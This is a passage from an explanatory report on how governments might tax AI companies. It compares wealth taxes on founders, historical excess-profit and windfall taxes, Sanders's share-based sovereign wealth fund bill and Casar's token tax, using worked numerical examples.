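Even when the value is agreed, a founder may not have enough cash to pay the tax. Fortune (2025) reported that Dylan Field, a founder of the design software company Figma, complained that founders could owe the California tax but couldn't use company stock to pay it. Selling shares also triggers tax on the gain. On Walczak's assumptions, federal and state capital gains taxes take about 37 percent, so the founder in the example would have to sell about $480 million of shares to pay a $300 million bill.

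Brian Galle, one of the drafters, answered in Fortune (2026) that it was "just nonsense" to think billionaires would have to sell a meaningful share of their assets to pay 1 percent a year. He said they can easily borrow. His answer is fair if the tax is based on the founder's shares, since the yearly payment on a $6 billion stake would be $60 million. If the tax were based on the founder's votes, the payment would be $600 million a year, a tenth of the stake.

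The 1 percent refers to an option to pay the tax in five yearly installments. The state would have charged 7.5 percent a year on the unpaid balance, raising the total from 5 percent to 5.75 percent of the founder's wealth. The tax owed would also have stayed fixed, so a founder whose lab collapsed in 2028 would still have owed tax on its 2026 value.

Founders with few listed assets had a second option, an account that deferred the tax until they took money out of the company, when the state would collect 5 percent of the amount withdrawn. If the founder in the example had put the whole stake into the account and later sold it for $20 billion, the tax would have been $1 billion. If it had sold for $500 million, the tax would have been $25 million. The founder would still have owed the tax after moving to another state, and the founder's estate would have had to pay it at death. This option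 largely removed the need for a valuation in 2026, because the tax would be based on the actual sale price.

Only people whose tax bill exceeded the value of all their listed assets could use the account, and only for the excess. A founder who also owned $1 billion of listed shares could defer $2 billion of a $3 billion bill, but none of a $300 million bill. A higher valuation of the founder's private stake could therefore make the founder eligible for deferral.

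France had a similar argument in 2025. Gabriel Zucman, who also worked on the California estimates, proposed a yearly minimum tax of 2 percent on fortunes above €100 million. That September, investors valued the French AI lab Mistral at €11.7 billion, and opponents of the tax pointed to its founders, who were very rich on paper though the company was not yet profitable. A founder with 8 percent of Mistral would have held about €940 million of shares and owed up to €19 million a year, far more than a startup salary.

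Zucman replied that such founders could pay in shares, which the state could hold or sell. A founder who handed over 2 percent of a stake every year would still have about 82 percent after ten years. Critics did not want the state to become a part owner of young companies, and the founder would gradually lose votes. France's National Assembly rejected the tax on October 31, 2025.

The objection was weaker than it sounded for Mistral in 2025, because investors put €1.7 billion into the company that September and could probably also have bought €19 million of a founder's shares. It is stronger for a company that goes years without a funding round. Two US bills would collect a tax in shares because this works even in those years, and 2 percent of a holding is the same number of shares whatever the price.

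### OpenAI's nonprofit and its 26 percent

A state may also have to judge a private lab's value when no tax is due. OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a company under its control to raise money from investors. The company capped investors' profits, at 100 times their investment for the first investors, and anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to replace this arrangement with ordinary shares. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, oversee charitable assets, so they had to consider whether the nonprofit would get enough for what it gave up.

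The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company. Staff had just sold shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $500 billion, which made the stake worth about $130 billion. The Foundation also kept the power to appoint the company's directors, and it will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Both attorneys general allowed the change in October 2025, after OpenAI agreed to conditions on safety and governance.

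The $130 billion measures what the Foundation received. What it gave up is harder to value, because the profits above the caps would be worth nothing in most futures and an enormous amount in a few. Suppose the investors' capped claims came to $1 trillion, and OpenAI would end up worth either $500 billion or, with a small probability, $10 trillion. (The figures are invented, and the calculation ignores discounting and the Foundation's right to extra shares.)

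| Chance of the $10 trillion outcome | Average value of profits above the caps | Average value of a 26 percent stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $90 billion | $155 billion |
| 5 percent | $450 billion | $254 billion |

The Foundation gains from the exchange if the chance of the extreme case is 1 percent, but loses heavily if it is 5 percent. The right to extra shares after a tenfold rise would offset some of its loss in the extreme case. Nobody can observe which chance is correct, and a funding round provides little evidence, because investors whose profits are capped would not pay for gains above the cap.

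The attorneys general had one outside bid to consider, a February 2025 offer of $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets from a group led by Elon Musk. It was a poor guide to a fair price in October because Musk ran a competing lab and was suing OpenAI, and because investors valued the company at much less than $500 billion when the group made the offer.

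## Excess profits taxes: wartime America, oil and gas, and AI

An excess profits tax is based on what a company earns, so tax authorities don't need to value its founders' shares. But the tax requires a measure of normal profit, and setting one can be nearly as hard for a company built on research.

A windfall is a gain that its owner neither worked for nor expected, such as an oil producer's extra income when a war abroad doubles the price of oil. Excess profit is profit above some normal level, whatever caused it. If 10 percent is a normal return, a shop whose return on capital rises from 3 to 6 percent after a rival burns down has had a windfall but no excess profit. A drug company that earns 40 percent on a medicine it spent ten years developing has made an excess profit, but it worked for that gain. Legislators mostly want to tax windfalls, but luck is hard to measure, so they tax excess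 profit or high prices instead.

The usual formula is:

tax = t × (profit − normal rate × capital)

Here t is the tax rate, and a company whose profit is below normal owes nothing. A base-period test compares profit with the company's average profit in earlier years rather than with a return on capital. A government can also tax the part of a price above a reference price, regardless of profit.

Suppose an oil company has $100 billion of capital and used to earn $12 billion a year. It now earns $18 billion by selling 500 million barrels at $80.

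| Test | What counts as normal | Amount taxed |
|---|---|---|
| Return on capital | 10 percent of $100 billion | $8 billion |
| Base period | Average past profit of $12 billion | $6 billion |
| Reference price | $70 a barrel | $5 billion |

Only the return-on-capital test requires valuing the company's assets. The base-period test requires past profits that are a fair benchmark for current ones, and a reference price requires a product sold in standard units.

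### Past earnings or invested capital

During the Second World War, US corporations subject to the excess profits tax could calculate their normal profit in whichever of two ways left less profit to tax. The Senate Finance Committee's *Excess Profits Tax Act of 1950* (1950), a report on a similar tax for the Korean War, describes both. A company could treat 95 percent of its average profit from 1936 to 1939 as normal, or it could claim a return on its invested capital of 8 percent on the first $5 million, 6 percent on the next $5 million and 5 percent on the rest. By the end of the Second World War, the tax rate on the excess was 85.5 percent, net of a partial postwar refund.

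Two invented companies show who benefited from the choice. (The figures ignore a $10,000 exemption.)

| $ million | Old manufacturer | New company |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit, 1936–39 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Invested capital | 30.0 | 2.0 |
| Normal profit by past earnings | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| Normal profit by invested capital | 1.70 | 0.16 |
| Profit in 1943 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Excess profit | 3.10 | 4.84 |

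The new company had barely started selling in the late 1930s and needed little equipment, so nearly all its wartime profit counted as excess. A ceiling helped such companies somewhat by limiting income tax and excess profits tax together to about 72 percent of a company's income.

### Section 722 and the profits that companies never earned

Section 722 of the tax code let some companies replace their actual past profit with a hypothetical one. It covered companies hit by a misfortune in the base period, such as a fire, a strike or a price war. It also covered companies that had changed their business in a way that raised its profit potential, and companies that did not yet exist in the late 1930s. To use it, a growing company had to prove what it would have earned in years when it had earned little or nothing.

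According to Time, 34,000 corporations filed claims covering $12 billion of tax they had paid, and the Bureau of Internal Revenue (now the IRS) issued a 210-page guide to claiming. The bureau decided each claim separately, and companies that disagreed could go to the Tax Court. The Senate Finance Committee called every case "a problem in research" and complained that the answer was largely a matter of subjective judgment. It added that the delays discriminated against companies without the time or money to prove their case.

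In the application considered in *Hewitt-Robins Inc. v. Comm'r of Internal Revenue*, the company estimated its normal profit from its results for 1925 to 1928, but called the amounts "merely estimates" and reserved the right to change them. National Screw, a manufacturer, argued that a change of management had raised its earning power. The bureau rejected its claims, but the U.S. Tax Court allowed relief in *Nat'l Screw & Mfg. Co. v. Comm'r of Internal Revenue* (1959) and set the company's hypothetical profit at $465,000 for 1940 and $475,000 for the later war years. In *Overland Corporation v. Commissioner* (1964), the court was still dealing with claims for 1942 to 1945 concerning Willys-Overland, which had built jeeps during the war.

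For the Korean War tax, the committee replaced most of this with formulas. A company with more than one abnormal year, for example, could multiply its total assets by its industry's average rate of return. This was quicker and left officials less discretion, but it assumed that a company resembled the rest of its industry.

A new AI lab would fare badly under either system. If it lost money from 2023 to 2025, a base-period test would count its entire first profit as excess. Under rules like section 722, it would then have to show what a lab with its researchers and models would have earned in a normal year, and AI labs have had few normal years to use as evidence. The 1950 formula would require choosing an industry. The average return might be generous for software companies and negative for AI labs, but with either choice, the measure of the lab's assets would omit most of the value of its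 weights.

The wartime law had also let companies assign some income to the years when they did the work that earned it. The committee ended this for products of long research projects, calling it "a potential loophole of major dimensions". Under a rule like the wartime one, an AI lab could assign much of this year's profit to the years when it trained the model.

### The crude oil tax of 1980

The US government controlled the price of domestic oil in the 1970s. When President Carter began lifting the controls in 1979, Congress wanted to recover part of what producers would gain. The Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s* explains that the resulting "windfall profit tax" was really an excise on the difference between the market price of a barrel and a base price that rose with inflation.

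The base price for oil from older fields averaged $12.81 in 1980, when the world price averaged $32.37. A major oil company that sold a barrel at the world price owed 70 percent of the $19.56 difference, or $13.69. Newly discovered oil had a higher base price and a much lower rate, because Congress wanted companies to keep exploring. The tax on a barrel could not exceed 90 percent of the profit from selling it. Refiners usually withheld the tax when they bought the oil.

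Officials forecast that the windfall profit tax on oil would raise $393 billion between 1980 and 1990, but it raised $80 billion. Some of that was tax on the government's own oil, and companies paid less income tax because they could deduct the windfall tax. After these adjustments, the government gained about $38 billion, compared with a forecast of $223 billion. Some analysts had expected oil to reach $50 to $60 a barrel by 1985, but by 1988 the price averaged $13.25, while the base price for older oil had risen to $19.54. There was no windfall left to tax, and Congress repealed the tax that August.

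A windfall tax should raise nothing when there is no windfall, so the shortfall is not evidence of bad design, but it is a reason for governments not to commit the revenue in advance. The harm to production is a more serious criticism. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the tax reduced domestic output by 1.2 to 8 percent, depending on how strongly producers respond to prices. For example, a well that cost $20 a barrel to run made $5 a barrel at a price of $25. The tax could take up to $4.50 of that, which left the owner little reason to repair the well or drill another like it.

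A reference price would be harder to set for AI than for oil. A barrel of oil in 1988 was much like a barrel in 1980, but AI companies keep replacing their products. A lab can also earn more in total while its prices fall.

### Britain's Energy Profits Levy

Britain introduced its Energy Profits Levy in May 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised oil and gas prices. The levy comes on top of two older taxes on North Sea profits, which the North Sea Transition Authority, the industry's regulator, lists at 30 and 10 percent. *Oil and gas revenues*, from the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official budget forecaster, gives the levy's history.

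| From | Levy | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 25% | 65% |
| January 2023 | 35% | 75% |
| November 2024 | 38% | 78% |

The levy lets companies deduct new investment, generally in full in the first year. It has no base period and no deduction for a normal return on capital. Suppose a company with plenty of other profit invests £100 at the 78 percent rate and receives £110 a year later. The deduction saves it £78 in tax, so it has risked only £22 of its own money. It pays £85.80 of tax on the £110 and keeps £24.20, which is 10 percent more than £22. This is the same return it would have earned without the tax, and nobody has to value the company's capital.

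This works only if the rate stays the same. A company that invested £100 before the levy began saved £40 and risked £60. If all its income from the project arrived after the rate had reached 78 percent, it would need £273 just to get its money back. (This leaves out smaller allowances.)

The government also added an investment allowance, which at first let companies deduct an extra 80 percent of their investment spending from the profits subject to the levy. Together with an older allowance, this meant that £100 of investment could save £91.25 in tax, leaving the company to bear only £8.75 of the cost. If the project then returned only £30, the company would keep £10.50 after tax at 65 percent, so it would profit from a project that had lost £70 before tax. The government cut the extra deduction to 29 percent for most spending in 2023 and abolished it in November 2024, except for projects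 that reduce emissions.

The levy had raised more than £11 billion by about the end of 2025, according to a minister's written answer published as Parallel Parliament's *Offshore Industry*. It raised £762 million in July 2026, down from £928 million a year earlier (RSM UK, *Energy profit levy revenues show year-on-year decrease despite oil price hikes*, 2026). The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) forecasts £9 billion between the 2026–27 and 2030–31 tax years. The OBR's March forecast, made before energy prices rose sharply, was £2.5 billion.

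In World Oil's *Windfall tax stays* (2025), producers said that the 78 percent rate made Britain less attractive for investment. Many have sold, merged or cut back their North Sea businesses. The levy can explain only part of the North Sea's decline, because production has been falling since the early 2000s, according to the OBR. Still, the government first promised that the levy would expire in December 2025, then extended it three times, so investors have reason to distrust an end date.

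By law it now ends in March 2030, or earlier if oil and gas prices both stay below set thresholds for six months. The OBR expects this to happen in September 2029. A permanent tax on high prices will replace it. In July, the UK government (2026) published draft legislation for a 35 percent charge on revenue above a threshold. S&P Global reports thresholds of $90 a barrel for oil and 90 pence a therm for gas, which will rise with inflation. A producer selling oil at $110 a barrel would owe $7 on each barrel. Britain is therefore moving from a surcharge on profit to a tax closer to the American one of 1980.

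### An AI company with $10 billion of profit

A hypothetical AI company earns $10 billion in a year. It has spent $40 billion on chips and buildings and $50 billion on research, and investors value it at $900 billion. The law treats a 10 percent return on capital as normal. The last column shows the tax owed at a rate of 50 percent on profit above that return.

| What counts as capital | Capital, $ billion | Normal profit | Excess profit | Tax |
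|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and buildings | 40 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Chips, buildings and past research | 90 | 9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Market value | 900 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

The profit is the same in every row, so a tax that was supposed to avoid a valuation depends almost entirely on one.

Market value is the easiest of these to reject, because it already includes the excess profit that investors expect. If investors thought the company would earn $10 billion a year forever and wanted a 10 percent return, they would value it at $100 billion. A normal profit of 10 percent on that value is $10 billion, so there would be no excess. Doubling the expected profit would double both the market value and the normal profit. A tax on this base would collect money only when profit turned out higher than investors had expected.

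A base that counts only chips and buildings treats the research as if it had cost nothing, although the company would have no product without it. The base would shrink further if the law took values from the tax return, because chips that the company had deducted in full when it bought them would count as zero. Almost all of the $10 billion could then be excess.

Including research requires an estimate of how quickly it loses value. Suppose the company spent the $50 billion evenly over the past five years. If research loses half its remaining value each year, about $19 billion is left and the excess profit is about $4.1 billion. If it loses a quarter each year, about $31 billion is left and the excess is about $3 billion. A dispute over this rate would resemble the one over how quickly model weights lose value when a company licenses them to a foreign affiliate.

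The company should also not get relief twice for the same research. If it deducts $10 billion of research spending from its excess profit and the tax rate is 50 percent, the state bears half the cost immediately. Adding the same $10 billion to capital would then shelter more profit in later years. Adding research spending from before the tax began would not give relief twice, because the company never deducted it under this tax.

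The Korean War bill offered a way to include past research without valuing it. Under its "historical capital" approach, a company added its past profits to the money shareholders had paid in, but did not subtract an overall loss. If investors had put in the whole $90 billion, the AI company's capital would be $90 billion, even though it had spent $50 billion of that on research. An auditor could check that figure against bank records.

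But the approach favors research paid for by investors. A division of an established company such as Alphabet might spend the same $50 billion out of yearly profits. The spending would reduce those profits, so it would never appear in the company's capital. The approach also counts money wasted on a bad idea the same as money spent on a good model.

A takeover could undo the tax under many definitions of capital. The 1950 bill generally counted intangible assets, including secret processes and goodwill, at what the company had paid for them. If a rival bought the AI company's assets for $900 billion in cash, it could claim that price as capital and $90 billion a year as normal profit. To prevent this, the law would have to keep the company's original capital figure after a sale. It would also need a rule like the one the Senate Finance Committee added against assets not held in good faith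 for the business. Otherwise the company could borrow $60 billion at 5 percent, put it in government bonds paying 5 percent and shelter another $6 billion of profit.

### Taxing only what investment does not need

Economists often use "rent" to mean income above the minimum needed to get someone to do the work or make the investment that earns it. If investors would have built a data center for a 10 percent return and it earns 30 percent, the other 20 points are rent. A tax of half the rent leaves them with 20 percent, so they still build it. An ordinary tax of half the profit would leave them with 15 percent, but it would cut the return on a data center that earns 12 percent to 6 percent, and investors would not build that one. Even Gordon and Patel, who would rather tax capital income in general, agree that a tax on a true windfall would not deter investment.

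Ramzanali lists a windfall profits tax among the options for taxing AI. Faivre and Cen's survey discusses rent-based taxes and describes recent work by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, which considers rent taxes alongside sovereign wealth funds and "windfall clauses", promises by AI companies to share extremely large profits. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which examines a heavily automated Britain, gives a reason to focus on rents. In its simulations, competition eventually removes the profit from owning robots, and most of the lasting surplus goes to the owners of AI technology, so a tax on robots would miss most of it. That result depends on a few companies keeping control of the best models.

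### Losses at the labs, profits at their suppliers

The leading labs report losses, so an excess profits tax on labs alone would currently raise little or nothing. Ramzanali notes that Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta do earn large profits from AI infrastructure and from products that distribute AI.

A lab with no profit has no excess profit to tax, so this is partly how the tax should work. Congress could still pass the law now, and it would raise money if large profits arrived. Companies would then know the rule before they invested, which is fairer than introducing a tax after one of them succeeds. The law could also let them carry unused normal profit forward, as the 1950 bill allowed for five years. A lab with $40 billion of capital that broke even for two years could add $8 billion to its normal profit in the third.

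An excess profits tax should cover more than AI labs, because their suppliers may earn the excess profit. Suppose labs collect $100 billion from customers and spend all of it. From that spending, a chip designer makes a $40 billion profit on $50 billion of capital, and a cloud company makes $15 billion on $200 billion. If the normal rate of return is 10 percent, the chip designer has $35 billion of excess profit, while the cloud company and the labs have none. A tax on every large company would apply to that excess profit without anyone having to decide which companies make AI. Faivre and Cen consider this decision difficult because "AI-ness" is hard to define and many companies contribute to one product.

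A general tax would also reduce the gain from moving profit between a lab and a supplier that owns part of it. If the supplier charged $5 billion more for compute, its profit would rise by as much as the lab's fell. But the two would still save tax if the supplier had unused normal profit, as the cloud company in the example does. A general tax would also reach successful companies unrelated to AI, and it would still not reach the foreign factories that make most advanced chips.

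### Risky projects

A successful lab may look extremely profitable because the failed labs are no longer there to bring down the average. Suppose a project costs $10 billion and has a one-in-five chance of returning $60 billion after a year, but otherwise returns nothing. The average payout is $12 billion, a 20 percent return, so investors who want 15 percent go ahead.

With a 50 percent tax on profit above a normal 10 percent return, a successful project still makes a $50 billion profit, of which $1 billion is normal. The tax is therefore $24.5 billion, and investors keep $35.5 billion. They still get nothing if the project fails, so their average payout falls to $7.1 billion. That is less than they put in, so they cancel the project.

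The project is still worth funding if the state shares losses at the same rate. After a failure, the state would pay investors half of their $10 billion loss and half of the $1 billion normal return they missed, or $5.5 billion. Investors would then get back $11.5 billion on average, a return of 15 percent. But voters might not like sending $5.5 billion to a failed AI lab, and few governments offer such refunds.

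Without refunds for losses, large companies have an advantage. Google's parent, Alphabet, could deduct a failed AI project from its other profits, but a startup with one product would have no other profits. It might sell itself to a profitable company that can use its losses. Similar deals already happen in the North Sea. The OBR expects recent mergers there to cost the government £1.3 billion by 2031–32, because they let profitable companies use their partners' old losses. Companies can deduct these losses under the older North Sea taxes but not under the Energy Profits Levy. An AI tax with the same exclusion wouldn't lose revenue to such mergers, but it would also ignore the years in which the labs lost money on research.

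Setting a higher normal rate of return is a cheaper alternative to refunds. At 25 percent, a company with $40 billion of capital could earn $10 billion a year before owing the tax. But this would also exempt returns of up to 25 percent on safe data centers with long contracts, whose investors might accept 8 percent.

### Profit that leaves as a license fee

A company can also avoid an excess profits tax by booking its profit in another country, as Facebook's 2010 transfer to Ireland showed for the ordinary corporate tax. The formula makes this more rewarding, because a group that keeps $40 billion of chips in the United States and books most of its profit abroad has a US company with a large normal profit and little or no excess.

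A country could calculate a group's worldwide excess profit and tax a share of it equal to the country's share of the group's sales. Suppose a group earns $10 billion worldwide on $40 billion of capital and makes half its sales in the United States. If a normal return is 10%, the excess is $6 billion, and the United States would tax half of it, wherever the group had booked it. The prices that the group's companies charge each other would no longer affect the US tax, but other countries might tax the same profit under their own rules.

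*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* recommends a levy on AI revenue, like Britain's digital services tax, or a tax withheld from license fees as they leave the country. Suppose a lab's British sales company collects £1 billion from customers, pays its foreign parent an £850 million license fee for the model and spends £100 million on other costs. Its profit is £50 million, so corporation tax at 25 percent raises £12.5 million. A 2 percent levy on revenue would raise £20 million, and a 10 percent withholding tax on the license fee would raise £85 million.

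Neither tax would require valuing the model or the company's capital. But Britain's tax treaty with the United States generally rules out withholding tax on royalties, so collecting the larger sum would require a new treaty or a different kind of tax. The revenue levy also ignores costs, so a lab that had lost money on every customer would owe the same £20 million.

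## Two US bills that avoid a valuation: paying in shares and taxing tokens

In the summer of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar each proposed a tax on AI companies that mostly avoids the need to value them. Sanders's bill would take half of the companies' shares, while Casar's would tax what they sell, measured partly in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Congress has not passed either bill.

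### Half of every class of share

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a Senate bill that Sanders released in June, would apply to any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI. Each company would issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held 50 percent of all shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as large a stake in the company.

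The Treasury would get half of every class of share. A founder with 2 percent of the shares and 20 percent of the votes would end up with 1 percent and 10 percent. This avoids the argument over what extra votes are worth, which caused trouble for California's Proposition 40. But it may not work for every company. If Anthropic issued the Treasury a second copy of its founders' special share, the two could not both carry 50.1 percent of the vote, and the bill has no provision for that case.

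In the bill, "AI" covers data centers, chips and other computing equipment, advanced robotics, and the development or sale of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations (single steps of arithmetic). *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes the Sanders plan as a tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but the bill would also cover chip makers and cloud companies. The sponsor's revenue estimate depends on including them. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* values the fund at $7 trillion, which implies companies worth about $14 trillion. Half of Anthropic, at its $965 billion valuation, would contribute less than $0.5 trillion.

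### Why the tax itself needs no price

Suppose officials estimate that a private lab is worth $300 billion. They could charge it half of that in cash or take half of its shares.

| What the lab turns out to be worth | Cash tax based on the estimate | Value of half the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $150 billion | $10 billion |
| $300 billion | $150 billion | $150 billion |
| $1 trillion | $150 billion | $500 billion |

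The cash tax is right only if the estimate is right. In the first case it would bankrupt the lab, and in the last the state would probably want to reopen the tax assessment, as the IRS did with Meta. Taking half of the shares gives the state half of the company in all three cases, so the two sides have no forecast or discount rate to argue about, and the lab doesn't have to raise cash. The penalty doesn't require a valuation either, because the bill calculates it by replacing 50 percent with 60, which would give the state a majority.

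However, the bill counts stock and partnership interests but not debt, so investors could keep more than half of the company's value by holding some of it as debt. Before the tax took effect, the $300 billion lab could give its shareholders $100 billion of notes, which are promises to pay them later. The shares would then be worth $200 billion, and the state's half would be worth $100 billion instead of $150 billion. The bill blocks a similar trick by counting shares that the company has bought back. It has no such rule for a dividend paid in notes, although the Treasury could try to write one.

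The tax is also less of a one-time event than its sponsor suggests, because whenever a company issued more shares, to investors or staff, it would have to give the Treasury an equal number. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the first payment, split equally between the state and private shareholders, and then raises $10 billion by selling new shares at a fair price. The company is now worth $110 billion, of which the state owns $55 billion and the new investors $10 billion. That leaves the earlier private shareholders with $45 billion, $5 billion less than before. A lab that needs more chips would therefore have a strong reason to borrow instead of selling shares.

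### Votes, payouts and selling the shares

A seven-member commission, appointed by the president from lists that congressional leaders supply, would vote the shares and choose as many directors as the shares allow. Exactly half of the votes is enough to block most decisions but not to pass one. The fund's directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, even when this conflicted with the interests of other shareholders. The commission could not use its votes to coordinate competing companies.

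Each year Congress could spend up to 5 percent of the fund's average market value, less running costs. On $7 trillion, that is about $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per American. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares. But the bill's text bars only payouts that "require the sale" of shares, which leaves open whether the commission could choose to sell some.

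Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends, but acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable. Since the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. Loss-making labs could contribute little to that, so the early payments would probably be much smaller than $1,000 unless the fund sold shares.

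### Where valuation comes back

The spending rule is the only part of the bill that explicitly requires a valuation. For shares without a market price, the Treasury would use the latest transaction, an appraisal or another reasonable method, and would update the figure at least once a year. In the earlier example, a funding round valued a lab at $300 billion when it was really worth $210 billion. The fund's half would support $7.5 billion of spending a year at the first value and $5.25 billion at the second. Using the wrong value here is much less serious than using it in a tax bill, because it doesn't change who owns what and the Treasury can correct it the next year.

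Deciding which assets belong to the AI company is harder. The bill gives companies 90 days to separate their AI business from everything else, and the Treasury takes half of only the AI business. SpaceX, which owns xAI, could probably separate its rockets from its models. Alphabet would have to divide up a search engine that uses the company's own models, chips and data centers. Suppose a group's AI business is worth $800 billion, including $200 billion of cash and customer contracts that could plausibly go to either side. If the group assigns them to the non-AI business, the Treasury's half falls from $400 billion to $300 billion.

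After the split, the two companies would still trade with each other, and at first the same private investors would own all of the former parent and half of the AI company. If the AI company undercharged the former parent by $1 billion a year, those investors would gain $1 billion through the parent and lose $500 million through the AI company, so the transfer pricing problem would remain. The state would be in a better position than the IRS was with Facebook, because its directors could refuse a bad deal and the bill bars the two companies from sharing directors. But its directors could do less about a long contract that the group had signed before the split.

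Applying the $200 million threshold also requires some valuation. A software company with 10 million customers paying $30 a month takes in $3.6 billion a year. If AI features account for 5 percent of what customers pay, its AI receipts are $180 million and it owes nothing. At 6 percent, its AI receipts are $216 million, and the company has to separate its AI business and give up half of it. To help the IRS find such companies, the bill would require businesses to report AI purchases above about $25 million a year. The reports would show what buyers paid for a product, but not how much of the price was for AI.

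### Objections and Sanders's replies

Requiring payment in shares makes the tax easy to assess but also creates its main legal risk. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, and in *Horne* (2015) the Supreme Court applied this to a federal program that made growers hand over as much as 47 percent of a year's raisin crop. Courts don't normally treat a tax as a taking, and companies taxed under Sanders's bill would issue new shares rather than surrender existing ones. But they could not choose to pay in cash, so the demand looks less like an ordinary tax. Adding a cash option would help the bill in court, but it would also require valuing the shares.

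The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, which would be unworkable here. The bill calls its tax an excise on AI activity, and excises are exempt from that requirement. But a court might decide that a tax measured by ownership is not an excise. In *Moore* (2024), the Supreme Court left open how to treat taxes on holdings.

Critics quoted by The Center Square say the tax would put American companies at a disadvantage and push AI work abroad. The bill addresses the second concern by treating a company that moves its headquarters abroad as American if its old shareholders still own more than half of it, or if it is still run from the United States and does significant business there. Companies with substantial business in their new country are exempt from this rule. The rule does not cover a lab founded in London or Toronto.

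The economic objection is strongest for those new labs. Every startup that later passed $200 million in sales would also lose half of its shares. An investor whose stake would have been worth $2 billion would expect $1 billion, and would still bear the whole loss if the startup failed. Taking half of an existing company, by contrast, can't undo the investment that built it. According to the bill's summary, the companies would bear the losses if AI shares fell, rather than the government. The state would have paid nothing for its shares, but payments to the public would shrink if those shares lost value.

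*Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the bill would also create a new regulatory regime for the technology industry. Sanders would probably agree, since he told reporters that the public needs "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful developments in AI. Other shareholders could therefore lose more than half of their wealth if the commission's votes made the companies less profitable. In June, Roll Call thought the bill unlikely to pass under Republican control, though President Trump had also talked about giving the public "pieces" of AI companies.

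### The token tax bill

The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Casar introduced in the U.S. House on August 6 with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, would charge AI companies 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliates, whichever is larger. The rates would rise if unemployment went above 5 percent. The money would pay for jobs in areas such as housing construction and child care.

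According to PolicyRisk's summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, the bill covers companies that develop, modify or sell access to large foundation models, with exclusions for some research and nonprofit uses. The summary lists the trigger for higher rates as U-4, a measure of unemployment that includes people who have given up looking for work because they think there are no jobs. A banking crisis unrelated to AI would also raise U-4, but the Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency.

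A 3 percent tax on the $16.3 billion of revenue in Anthropic's prospectus would be about $490 million. Sanders's bill would take about a thousand times as much from the company, though most of that would be a one-time payment rather than an annual one.

In a New York Times interview, republished in MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026), Casar explained that taxing the higher of the two measures is meant to stop companies from "gaming the system" by changing what counts as a token. That would work, because a company can redefine its tokens without changing its revenue. But the token measure would seldom determine the tax, because 2 percent of token value exceeds 3 percent of revenue only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue. If a company sells all of its tokens at market price, its token value and revenue are about equal, so it would pay 3 percent of revenue.

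The token measure matters for companies that give a lot of tokens away. Suppose a lab has $10 billion of AI revenue and also runs a free chatbot. At the prices the lab charges business customers, the free tokens would be worth $8 billion, so the lab would owe $360 million on a total of $18 billion. The lab could argue that people who use the free chatbot would never pay business prices, and that the free tokens are worth $4 billion at most. The token measure would then give $280 million, so the lab would pay the higher $300 million due on revenue. According to PolicyRisk, the bill uses the "fair market value" of the tokens, so it would still require a valuation, though a smaller one.

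Many economists would rather raise corporate taxes, since a tax on something like tokens discourages businesses from using them even where they would raise productivity. Casar sees slower adoption as an advantage because it gives workers time to adjust. He also argues that a tax on AI use would grow along with job losses, whereas corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI. His second argument is stronger if AI replaces many workers. If AI mostly makes workers more productive, the tax would slow those gains too.

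### Taxing tokens or taxing calculation

A government could instead tax the calculation that a model performs, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). In *Position*, the Oxford researchers Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) prefer a tax on tokens. In their example, a model writes a website's code in 1,000 tokens, and the model's developer later halves the calculation needed to produce the same tokens. The website would still replace as much human work and a tax on tokens would still raise the same amount, but a tax on calculation would raise half as much.

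This is correct for a fixed charge per token. However, the paper's proposed tax is a percentage of the price the customer pays for tokens, and competition may force the developer to pass its savings on. The table starts with a website for which each kind of tax raises 10 cents and shows how much each tax raises after various changes.

| What changes | Tax on calculation | Fixed tax per token | Percentage of price |
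|---|---|---|---|
| Half the calculation, same price | 5 cents | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| Half the calculation, half the price | 5 cents | 10 cents | 5 cents |
| The model needs only 500 tokens, same price per token | 5 cents | 5 cents | 5 cents |
| Tokens are twice as long, same price for the website | 5 cents | 5 cents | 10 cents |

The first row is the paper's example. In the third row, the model now does the job in fewer steps, an improvement as ordinary as cheaper calculation, and none of the taxes stays the same. Tokens therefore measure work done somewhat better than FLOPs do, but not reliably.

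Tokens also differ in value between models. Suppose a million tokens cost 50 cents from a small model and $25 from a frontier model. A fixed tax of $1 per million tokens would triple the first price and add 4 percent to the second. A tax on computation would reflect this difference better, because larger models generally use more computation per token. Irwin and colleagues would set separate rates for different families of models, but officials choosing those rates would have to judge what each family's tokens are worth.

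### How companies could shrink the count

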